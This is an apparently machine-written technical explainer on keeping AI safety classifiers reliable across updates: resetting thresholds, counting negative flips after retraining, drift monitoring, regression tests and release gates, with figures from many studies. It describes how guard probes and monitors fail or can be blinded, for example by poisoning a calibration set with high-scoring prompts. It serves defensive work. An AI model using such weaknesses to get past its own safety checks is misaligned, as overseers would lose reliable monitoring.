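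The best-documented case of unannounced score changes is Perspective, a free Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Google retrained the model without publishing a changelog or letting users keep an old version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also reordered a toxicity ranking of 37 language models, although the text scored was the same.

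Perspective's scores were hard to interpret even without retraining. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Google normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity on that dataset, it would mean only about an 8% chance on a site where 1% of comments are toxic.

### Setting the threshold again

After any update that can change the scores, the developer needs to derive the threshold again. A workable procedure has six steps.

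1. Set limits on both misses and false positives before looking at the new scores. Matching the old false-positive rate is not enough. If an update lowers the mean harmful score in the worked example from 4 to 3.5, keeping false positives at 0.1% raises misses from 18% to 34%.
2. Check that the labels on the stored calibration set still fit the policy. Add recent harmless traffic, and score everything with the new version.
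3. Sort the harmless scores. For a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 100,000 harmless items, put the threshold at the 101st-highest score, so that 100 items lie above it. If several categories have their own thresholds, check the combined rate as well. Ten categories at 0.1% each could together block up to 1% of harmless requests.
4. Measure both error rates on new items that played no part in the choice, and report misses separately for each kind of harm.
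5. Ask people who didn't design the policy to review items that score near the threshold.
6. Record the threshold with the classifier version, the calibration data and the reason for the choice.

If no threshold meets both limits, the developer has to improve the classifier or accept a weaker safety claim.

Estimating a low false-positive rate precisely takes many harmless items. With only 10,000, about ten would lie above the threshold in step 3, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.18%.

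The fresh items in step 4 matter even more. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests text-similarity filters for AI agents, set a threshold that raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new harmless replies with different templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Chance can't explain this, because zero alarms in 192 would normally imply a rate below about 1.6%. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also cut the real problems caught for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

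Separate results for each kind of harm can show a loss that a new threshold can't repair. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* includes a test of a probe after an attacker tampers with the main model. The probe counts as "blinded" to a category if its recall for that category falls by at least 10 points, both at the old threshold and at one re-set on the stored calibration data. Even when the overall rates match, the new version may miss attacks that the old one caught. These misses are called negative flips.

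*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI systems that coordinate medical care, recommends a similar procedure. The system first records its verdicts without acting on them. Clinicians who did not write the rules then review a sample with extra cases near the cutoff, and the person responsible for the rules weighs missed problems against the burden of alerts. The threshold needs recalibration after any material change, including a change of the main model. *ClinGuard* suggests a few hundred cases for each type of decision as a working minimum. That may be enough to find unclear rules, but it is far too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The sample also needs reweighting to estimate error rates in ordinary traffic, because it contains extra cases near the cutoff.

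### What stored scores can replace

A developer who changes only the threshold can recalculate the overall error rates, the error rates for each category, and how much logged traffic the classifier would have blocked at the new threshold. This works only if the logs contain scores and not just decisions. When Mistral's service blocks a request, it returns the score, threshold and model version, and an application can save all three.

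When the system checks answers as they stream, the scores stored for each token show where a lower threshold would have stopped an answer. If the threshold rises, the developer has to generate and score the rest of the answer, because the old system stopped the model before it wrote the text that would now follow.

In a two-stage system, raising the first-stage threshold sends fewer exchanges to the stronger classifier, which has already scored all of them. Lowering it adds exchanges that the stronger classifier hasn't scored, so the developer has to run that classifier on them.

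A retrained classifier can score the stored text again. But if the main model has changed too, the stored answers may be out of date because the new model would write different ones. A probe also needs fresh activations from the new model.

Stored scores from a red-team exercise can show which of the old attacks would get past a higher threshold, but not how long attackers would need against the new system, because they would have tried different things if the system had responded differently.

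A moderation endpoint's customers can compare two versions on new text only while both are running. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against the old and new models before they switch. Perspective's users have until the service closes on December 31, 2026, to compare it with a replacement, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but nobody will be able to use it to score new text after it closes.

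## Retraining a classifier: how a better average can hide new gaps

Retraining a classifier, unlike changing its threshold, doesn't shift its errors in a predictable direction. The retrained version may block more attacks in total and still let through some that the old version stopped.

### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. It can be a harmful request that now passes or a harmless one that the classifier now blocks. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in the overall error rate shows only the difference between the two:

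change in error rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

Suppose a developer runs both versions of a classifier on the same 2,000 attacks. The old version blocks 1,900 and the new one 1,940, so the miss rate falls from 5% to 3%. Comparing the results attack by attack also shows whether the new version misses any attacks that the old one blocked.

| | New version blocks | New version misses | Total |
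|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 1,870 | 30 | 1,900 |
| Old version misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 1,940 | 60 | 2,000 |

The new version stops 70 attacks that the old version missed but lets through 30 that the old version stopped. The negative flip rate is 30 out of 2,000, or 1.5%, and these 30 attacks make up half of the new version's 60 misses. The totals alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 60.

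Suppose that 24 of the 30 are in a single category of 100 attacks, where the old version blocked 96. If the new version also misses the four that the old one missed, it blocks only 72. The miss rate in that category rises from 4% to 28%, while across the other 1,900 attacks it falls from 5.1% to 1.7%. The average would be a fair guide if attackers spread their attempts across categories in the same proportions as the test set, but an attacker who finds the weak category can keep using it.

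The term "negative flip" comes from image recognition. Earlier research on backward-compatible training, which aimed to make new models work alongside old ones, measured compatibility by the overall error rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) proposed counting negative flips instead, because users of photo software notice each new mistake even when there are fewer mistakes in total. The paper compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images. Retraining can therefore cause negative flips even if the developer changes nothing on purpose.

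Yan and colleagues also compare the flip rate with the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, which is (1 − old error rate) × new error rate. In the example above, this is 0.95 × 0.03, or 57 attacks in 2,000. The actual number, 30, is about half that, so the new version partly repeats the old one's mistakes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now also use negative flips to study updates to language models.

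### Why retraining opens gaps

One cause is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new examples changes the same weights that encode what the classifier learned earlier, so it can lose old abilities if the old examples are no longer in the training set. According to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), many methods reduce this forgetting considerably but give no formal guarantee against it.

The amount of forgetting depends on how the developer updates the classifier. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, updated a small guard model on ten kinds of attack and then tested it on 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. Its F1 score on those prompts was 80 when they retrained all the weights, and 85 when they froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. Both versions caught nearly all of the new attacks.

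Yang and colleagues also updated one guard on all ten attacks in turn and concluded that it kept what it had learned. But after each update they tested it only on the attack they had just trained it on, so the experiment can't show whether later updates made it worse against earlier attacks.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned guard models on 2,000 harmless examples of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful prompts refused fell from 85% to 0% for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard. This is weak evidence about normal retraining because the test had only 20 harmful prompts and scored the outputs by keywords. The training data also contained no classification examples, so the models may simply have stopped giving verdicts in the usual form.

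Retraining on too narrow a set of examples can also create gaps. If the new examples all resemble one reported attack, the classifier may learn the attack's surface features, then miss variations of it and block harmless text that looks similar. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested a related mistake while updating a guard model for the security company Sangfor. When they added only the new examples that the current version got wrong or was unsure about, the retrained model caught 89.9% of requests for help with gambling and had a false-positive rate of 8.8%. Adding some easier examples raised the detection rate to 98.9% and cut the false-positive rate to 1.5%.

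Some apparent flips after a policy rewrite are intended. Suppose the new policy allows 20 test requests that the old policy prohibited, and the old version of the classifier blocks all 20 while the new version lets them through. These would count as 20 negative flips under the old labels but 20 positive flips under the new ones, so the developer should score both versions against the new labels. Outdated labels in the training set are a bigger problem, because the classifier is then trained on two conflicting rules.

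Training on new data can also change how a classifier labels unrelated requests. It uses the same weights for every request, so moving the boundary between harmful and harmless in one area can move it in others.

### Seven versions of one guard model

Sangfor's updates show this last effect in a product. The company deployed version 0 of its guard model on March 30, 2026, and Ming and colleagues describe six further versions, each prompted by a threat that the previous version had missed. For each version, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on the examples kept from all rounds so far, which should limit forgetting. They ran all seven versions on the same 15 test sets.

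Version 2 added training on false claims about which country a territory belongs to. The table gives F1 scores, including those for LogicBreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| LogicBreak | 78.2 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
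| Average of all 15 sets | 77.8 | 81.9 | 89.9 | 92.8 |
| Average without territorial claims | 81.6 | 80.7 | 89.2 | 92.3 |

Between versions 1 and 2, the average score rose by 4.1 points, but scores fell on 10 of the 15 sets. The whole improvement in the average came from better scores on the threat that version 2 was built to stop. Many of the losses were a point or two and could be ordinary variation between training runs. The 7.4-point drop on LogicBreak is harder to explain that way, and the score stayed below its version 1 level until version 6, which was trained on that kind of disguise.

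Sangfor's release rule allows a drop of up to 5 points on any threat from an earlier round. The drop on LogicBreak was larger, but the rule didn't apply because no earlier round had covered that kind of attack.

Something similar happened within a single round, when Ming and colleagues added a corrective training stage before releasing version 5. This stage penalised misses more heavily than false positives. Scores rose on all five threats in the training data, but the score on a sixth threat, which the guard had not yet been trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

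The guard improved a great deal over the whole period. Version 6 scored higher than version 0 on 14 of the 15 sets and only 0.2 points lower on the other. However, F1 scores give the net result for each set and combine misses with false positives, so they don't show how many individual requests were classified differently. Even in a set where its score rose, version 6 may miss attacks that an earlier version would have blocked.

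### Training a version to keep old successes

A developer can also try to prevent flips during training. Yan and colleagues did this by adding a penalty whenever the new model's output moved away from the old model's, with extra weight on items that the old model got right. For each item, the penalty is

[α + β × 1(old model correct)] × D(new output, old output)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, D measures the distance between the outputs, and α and β set the strength. In one test with two training runs of the same network, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%. The new model's overall error rate hardly changed, at 30.5% instead of 30.3%.

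This method can create new failures when someone is attacking the system. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers against a program that searches for small changes to an image that will fool them. They ran the search separately against each version and counted an image as flipped if the search failed against the old version but succeeded against the new one. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, between 2% and 6% of test images flipped.

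Angioni and colleagues then applied the method from Yan and colleagues to ten updates. The method reduced ordinary negative flips by 1.6 percentage points on average but raised the error rate under attack by 15 points. In the worst case, the error rate under attack rose from 41% to 84%. A variant that also trained on attacks reduced ordinary flips by 1 point and left robustness almost unchanged.

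These were small image classifiers, so the effects may differ in size for safety classifiers that read text. But the same distinction applies to both. Replaying stored attacks shows whether the new version still blocks those exact texts, and a developer could train a classifier to pass that test while making it easier to attack in other ways.

### Anthropic's rapid-response experiment

Speed is a large part of the case for retraining. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) describes an experiment on how well a quickly retrained classifier handles later attacks. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues and split them into an earlier and a later half. Language models wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these variations. On the later half, the attack success rate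 fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but putting it into production could add days.

In a half of about 8,000 prompts, those rates correspond to roughly 880 successful attacks before retraining and 42 after it. A negative flip among the attacks must be a miss by the new classifier, so at most about 42 of the later attacks can have flipped. This is a strong result, but Anthropic doesn't break down the remaining successes, so they could be scattered or all belong to one method. The report also compares an older classifier system, which blocked 93.1% of a set of earlier attacks, with the release candidate, which blocked 98.3% of them, but it gives no item-by-item results.

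The retrained classifier did worse on a set of harmless advanced biology questions, where the false-positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. At least 3.6% of the questions therefore flipped from allowed to blocked. Anthropic thinks the new classifier probably blocked more general biology, and expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce the problem.

Splitting the data by time makes the test more realistic than splitting it at random. A random split would put close copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could do well by recognising them. With a split by time, it trains only on attacks that a defender would already have seen.

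Like any replay of old red-team prompts, the split doesn't test how attackers would respond to the new classifier. Some red-teamers probably also kept refining their earlier methods, which would make the later half easier for the classifier to catch than attacks from a new group.

A classifier that isn't retrained can also miss more jailbreaks over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In another comparison, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. The detector labelled its own new training data, so people didn't have to label any after the first month.

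This works when attacks change gradually. A completely new kind of attack may get past the detector and then be added to the training data labeled as harmless. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector and that the correct label for a request never changes, so their results don't cover determined attackers or policy rewrites.

### Drift in one kind of harm

A developer who doesn't retrain on a fixed schedule has to decide when to update the classifier. One option is to watch for drift, a change in the requests the classifier receives. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, argue that a measure of overall drift can miss the changes that matter most for safety. They ran several monitors at once on a classifier of toxic comments. One compared the mix of short letter sequences in old and new comments. Others tracked attacks on people's identity, the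 classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicted, and the toxic comments it missed.

In a test on later comments from the same source as the training data, overall drift was 0.08, below the trigger of 0.30. But the share of comments that attacked someone's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 points. The share that the classifier flagged barely changed, so a team that tracked only how much was blocked would have seen nothing unusual.

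The contrast depends partly on the settings. Xin and colleagues chose the triggers by hand, and a stricter trigger for overall drift would have fired too. Two of the most useful monitors also relied on labels, and in live use, labels for missed harm may arrive late or not at all.

Xin and colleagues compared three responses to the drift. They left the classifier alone, retrained it on 800 random recent comments balanced between toxic and harmless, or retrained it on a "hard-mix" of 800 comments, most of them chosen because the classifier was likely to get them wrong. The target for hard-mix was 280 toxic comments that the classifier would probably miss, 200 related to identity attacks, 200 harmless ones that it would probably flag, and 120 on which it was most uncertain. The table gives averages over three training runs. The harder test is DynaHate, a separate hate-speech collection.

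| | Recall, later comments | Accuracy, later comments | Recall, DynaHate | Accuracy, DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 84.5% | 81.5% | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| Random balanced | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| Hard-mix | 87.8% | 83.3% | 85.2% | 60.1% |

Hard-mix had the highest recall in both tests, but retraining may not account for all of the gain. Xin and colleagues used recent data to set a new threshold for each retrained classifier, but left the original classifier at its old threshold. A fairer comparison would have included the original classifier with a new threshold. On DynaHate, the published figures imply that hard-mix raised the false-positive rate from about 63% to 71%, so part of the extra recall probably came from flagging more content overall.

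The comparison between the two retraining methods is also uncertain. The reported numbers of missed comments fit the reported recall only if the random-balanced version was tested on a different mix of toxic and harmless comments. *DriftGuard* also doesn't compare the classifiers item by item, so a retrained version with higher recall could still miss toxic comments that the original caught.

### When the main model changes instead

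A classifier can also get worse when the developer updates the main model and leaves the classifier alone. The effect depends on what the classifier reads. An input classifier that reads only the user's text gives stored prompts the same scores as before. An output classifier may receive answers in a new style, or harmful details that the old model couldn't provide. A probe is the most vulnerable to the update because it reads the new model's activations.

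In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text. They then disturbed the embeddings while keeping the classifier fixed. According to the abstract, a disturbance of 0.02, or a rotation of about 1 degree, cut the classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

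If a real update did this, choosing a new threshold wouldn't help, because the classifier would no longer rank harmful items above harmless ones. Average confidence would also be a poor way to detect the problem. In the experiment it fell by only 14%, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had confidence above 80%.

But Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift mathematically instead of updating a model, and they warn in their appendix that real updates may behave differently. The size of the disturbance also seems wrong. In their main version, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. That noise has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, while the embedding itself has length 1. This turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, which is a very large change.

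Another version moved every embedding by the same small amount in one direction. This turns the embeddings by about 1 degree, but it should shift all of a linear classifier's scores by almost the same amount and leave their order nearly intact, so a collapse in ROC-AUC is hard to explain. The paper's estimate for the random noise is also puzzling, because it puts the signal-to-noise ratio at 2.79, at which a typical verdict would change only about 5% of the time.

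Sahoo and colleagues also report that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% harder to separate in a model trained to follow instructions. However, that model had 4 billion parameters and the comparison model had 0.6 billion, so the difference may come from size.

The recommendation to retrain the classifier with every model update is cautious, but the figures behind it can't show that each update breaks the classifier. A developer can test an update by running the same labelled requests through the old and new main models and counting how many of the probe's verdicts change in each category. If the probe still ranks the requests well, a new threshold may be enough. If it no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones, it needs retraining on the new model's activations.

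## Testing a new classifier version before and during release

A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version to find what has become worse. To test a safety classifier this way, a developer runs the old and new versions on the same items, compares their verdicts on each item, and then tests the whole system with the new version in place. Ordinary mistakes in this procedure can make a weaker classifier look like an improvement, but most of them leave signs a developer can look for.

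### Keeping everything else the same

When comparing two versions of a classifier, the developer should keep everything else the same, including the main model, the test items and the program that runs the test. If the classifier classifies the model's answers, the developer should store one set of answers and run both versions on it.

Even a small repair to the test program can change results. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers corrected a padding error in the software around a video model without changing the model or its tests. The correction changed 41 of 2,024 verdicts, but accuracy moved by only 0.2 percentage points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If the researchers had also replaced the model, they could not have told which of the two changes altered each verdict.

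The grader has to stay the same too. In tests of a whole system, a language model often decides whether an answer contains harmful help, and the provider may replace that model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. Changing the version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. One new version gave 93% of the proposals an identical score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A yes-or-no judgement about harm may be more stable than a score for a research proposal, but the developer has to check. The usual sign of a changed grader is that the old classifier's stored answers no longer get the recorded score. If the grader has to change, the developer can regrade the stored answers for both classifiers with the new one.

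*Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a short code that reveals any later change to the file. It also keeps the outputs of every classifier version. These records let a developer compare a new classifier with any earlier version.

Some verdicts can change even when the classifier stays the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that rounding errors can make the same language model give different outputs on different hardware, or when it processes a request alongside different ones. Running the old version twice on the same inputs shows how many changed verdicts to expect from rounding errors alone.

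### Three kinds of test items

A persistent attack set contains attacks that earlier versions blocked and every jailbreak the developer has fixed. It stays the same from one version to the next, so it catches negative flips, which are attacks that the old version blocked but the new one misses. A fresh set contains attacks that nobody used in training or in choosing the threshold. A sample of harmless traffic shows how many legitimate users the new version would block. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed AI systems, also recommends testing every update on a persistent set and a fresh one.

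The persistent set becomes less useful if its attacks leak into the training data, which happens easily because developers retrain on the attacks they know about. A high score on old items and a much lower score on new ones is a sign of this leakage. In an extreme case reported in *GuardNet* (2026), a widely used detector had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 unseen items. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while one of IBM's models lost only 6.5 percentage points.

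Such a gap doesn't prove that test items leaked. Many of Young's new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may have been harder to recognise. To check for leakage, a developer can search the training data for copies of test items and reword some old attacks without changing their meaning. A classifier that memorised the originals will do worse on the reworded versions.

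Another mistake is to choose and judge a version on the same data. Developers often train several candidates and keep the one with the best score, but that score is too high on average because the winner was partly lucky. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested the common rule of accepting any update that scores better in validation, using general and medical prediction tasks rather than safety classifiers. On new data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as the old model or worse. That share was 38% to 64% for updates with validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for those with gains above two points. A small gain by the best of several candidates is therefore weak evidence of improvement until a separate dataset confirms it.

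Cunningham and colleagues built their attack set only from exchanges by red-teamers whose work had never been in the training data. But in one experiment they used the same set both to choose the weights for combining a probe with an external classifier and to measure the result. This probably made little difference, since equal weights did nearly as well.

A public dataset of harmless items can't replace the developer's own traffic in testing, because a classifier's refusal rate can differ between the two. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%.

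The test also has to use the threshold the developer will deploy. A common mistake is to check only how well the classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, one update to the main model raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, moved by less than 0.006. Across the updates in the study's first phase, a check based on ranking caught 2% of the cases where the false-positive rate doubled or halved. A check that estimated the rate from stored harmless prompts caught 92% of them and correctly cleared 90% of the other cases.

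The stored prompts need protection from tampering because the developer may also use them to set the threshold again. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores to a set of 1,000 harmless ones, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate will leave only those ten above it. This threshold is so high that the probe misses almost all harmful prompts. In the study, probes with a threshold set this way flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

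### Results for each group, then for the whole system

The developer should report misses and false positives separately for each harm category, language, range of conversation lengths and product surface (a place where people use the model, such as a chat app or a programming interface). These separate results can show that the new version does worse for one group, with more negative flips than positive ones, even though the overall result has improved.

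Cases missing from a test are harder to notice than bad results. For example, Sangfor's update process handles only single requests and single exchanges, because nearly all of its customers' traffic takes that form, so it can't show whether a new version has become worse in long conversations. The process also failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and people had to take over.

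Testing every combination of groups is rarely possible. Ten categories, five languages, three conversation lengths and three surfaces make 450 combinations. A practical compromise is to report results separately by category, language, conversation length and surface, and also for a few important combinations chosen before seeing the results.

After the classifier passes testing on its own, the developer runs requests through the full system, including the routing, the fallback model and the code that stops a streaming answer. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system can fail even when each component scores well, for instance if a router that is accurate on average sends the most dangerous requests down the least protected path. For each request, the developer should record what the user received, such as a refusal, a partial answer, a fallback answer or an error.

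Component tests alone can miss cases where the log records a block but the user still receives harmful text. Young found another fault, visible only in the actual output, in which two guard models sometimes responded to a harmful request by writing harmful content instead of giving a verdict. A system that treats any unexpected output as "safe" would let such a request through.

### What a clean result can prove

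Suppose a new version blocks all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate were p, and the attacks were independent random draws, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the new version catches all 300 test attacks of one kind, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate on that kind of attack is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after zero misses in n attacks is 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks with no misses. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

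These figures are too optimistic if the attacks resemble each other. If the 300 items are 30 variations on each of ten methods, and the classifier either catches all the variations of a method or misses them all, the test effectively has ten items. Zero misses in ten only puts an upper bound of about 26% on the miss rate.

The calculation also doesn't cover attackers who adapt, because they look for an attack the classifier misses and then reuse it, instead of choosing attacks at random. A classifier that misses one attack in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing the 300-item test without a miss. But an attacker who makes 10,000 different attempts at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one gap, and someone who learns from each block could find one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in their bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one system without finding a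 universal jailbreak, but that experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. Only testing by people or programs that adapt to the new version can measure this risk.

### Comparing two versions on the same items

When both versions classify the same items, only their disagreements show which is better. Kübler and colleagues use a form of McNemar's test, a standard method for such paired results. If neither version is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one.

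Suppose 15 attacks get different verdicts, 11 of them negative flips and 4 positive. If negative and positive flips were equally likely, the chance of 11 or more negative flips would be 5.9%, just above the usual 5% threshold. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that this exact form of the test detects real differences considerably less often than the "mid-p" form, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The mid-p value here is 3.8%, so the choice of test would determine whether the developer reports a significant loss. The developer should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

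A new version may be worse than the old one even if a test finds no significant loss, because a small test can miss a real loss. A non-inferiority test is stronger. The developer sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and releases the new version only if the data show that the true loss is smaller.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that lowers one group's score by 2.2 points, when the largest drop allowed is 2. The table shows how often three release rules would let the update through, with 512 test items in each group.

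| Release the update if | One group | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated loss is within the limit | 41% | 41% |
| No group has a significant loss beyond the limit | 93% | 99.7% |
| The data show that every group's loss is within the limit | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The middle rule gets worse with more groups because the usual correction for running many tests requires stronger evidence of each loss. The simulated loss was barely over the limit, so releasing this update would do little damage. But the rule can also miss large losses when the data are noisy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a true loss of 20 points, a limit of 5 and a standard error of 10, the middle rule would allow the update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

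The cost of the stronger rule is a larger test. Kübler and colleagues show that if two versions are equally accurate and disagree on a share f of n items, the standard error of the measured difference is √(f/n). For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing an equally good version, the margin m has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors wide. This gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / m²

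With disagreement on 5% of items and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 3,100.

| Share of verdicts that differ | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 5% | 770 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 6,200 | 24,700 |

The developer needs about 3,100 harmful items to test for extra misses and as many harmless ones to test for extra false positives. Using the same items for both versions still saves work. If each version missed 5% of attacks, separate samples would require about 5,900 attacks per version, instead of 3,100 shared by both.

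Requiring every category to pass makes the test even harder to pass. With 3,100 attacks in each of ten categories, an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing each one but only an 11% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent. Raising the overall chance to 80% would take about 6,700 attacks per category. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, where their procedure rejected every update because the tests were too small.

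If a developer keeps adjusting a classifier after failed tests and retesting it on the same items, a version will eventually pass by luck or because the developer has fitted it to the test. A weaker result on new items after several attempts on one set is a sign of this. Zhang and colleagues therefore require new data for another attempt, unless the developer planned for repeated testing from the start. Their guarantee covers only the groups and kinds of requests in the test, so it doesn't extend to future changes in traffic.

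### The change rate between versions

Abbas and colleagues propose a simpler measure of how much an update changes a system's behaviour. If g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or escalating, the change rate is

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

The developer estimates D as the share of items in the regression set whose outcome differs between the two versions. In the earlier example of a retrained classifier, 30 of 2,000 attacks flipped from blocked to missed and 70 flipped the other way, so D is 5%. The measure needs no labels, and it produces a list of requests for people to inspect.

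D doesn't show whether the changes are good or bad. If all 100 flips had been negative, D would still be 5%. Abbas and colleagues also point out that D can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, a fallback model might begin to give dangerous details, and every outcome would still count as "fallback answer". They recommend scoring correctness as well.

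The result also depends on the mix of items. A regression set full of obvious attacks will give a low rate even if the new version handles borderline requests very differently. Because D compares consecutive versions, it can stay low at each update while the small changes add up to a large one. *RADE* proposes the measure without testing it, so it offers no evidence about what rate should cause concern.

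### A gated update loop

Some developers use these tests as a release gate, a fixed rule for whether a new version may replace the old one. Besides its 5-point limit on losses against earlier threats, Sangfor's rule requires an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat. If that score is below 90, the system generates new training data. Other failures lead to the corrective training stage, and people may take over after a second failure. According to Ming and colleagues, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026.

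*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a more detailed loop. It leaves the safety classifier unchanged and adds two small probes that read the classifier's internal activity. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If a verdict is probably wrong, the system reverses it. When traffic changes, the loop usually updates only the probes.

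1. **Alarm.** A monitor counts how often the probes doubt the classifier's verdicts. It raises an alarm if the count stays above its normal level, and it needs no labels to do this.
2. **Audit.** The developer labels 300 items with the mix of traffic present at the alarm. Auditing older traffic instead would produce an update that does well in the audit but doesn't help with the new attack.
3. **Separate training and calibration.** Each labelled item helps either to train the probes or to calibrate their probabilities, never both. Using the same items for both tends to make the probes overconfident, which shows when they make more errors on new items than their probabilities predict.
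4. **Held-out test.** The updated probes face another 300 labelled items that played no part in the update.
5. **Acceptance within tolerances.** The update passes if recall is no more than 5 points below its level before the change in traffic, and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points above.
6. **Escalation.** If the update fails, the developer labels more items, up to 1,200 in four attempts. After that, the developer fine-tunes the classifier itself and refits the probes.

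Sandoval and Topcu tested the loop on Meta's Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated attack campaigns, each of which gradually added one kind of harmful request to recorded traffic. They ran each campaign ten times. The monitor detected all ten campaigns in every run, typically when the harmful requests made up about 11.5% of traffic, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without an attack. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the classifier's scores over time, detected every campaign only slightly later and raised no false alarms.

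In a separate set of 100 episodes, updating the probes was enough to pass the gate in 79, and 64 of those passed on the first audit. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 accepted updates, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. "Repaired" therefore means only that the system was within the tolerances.

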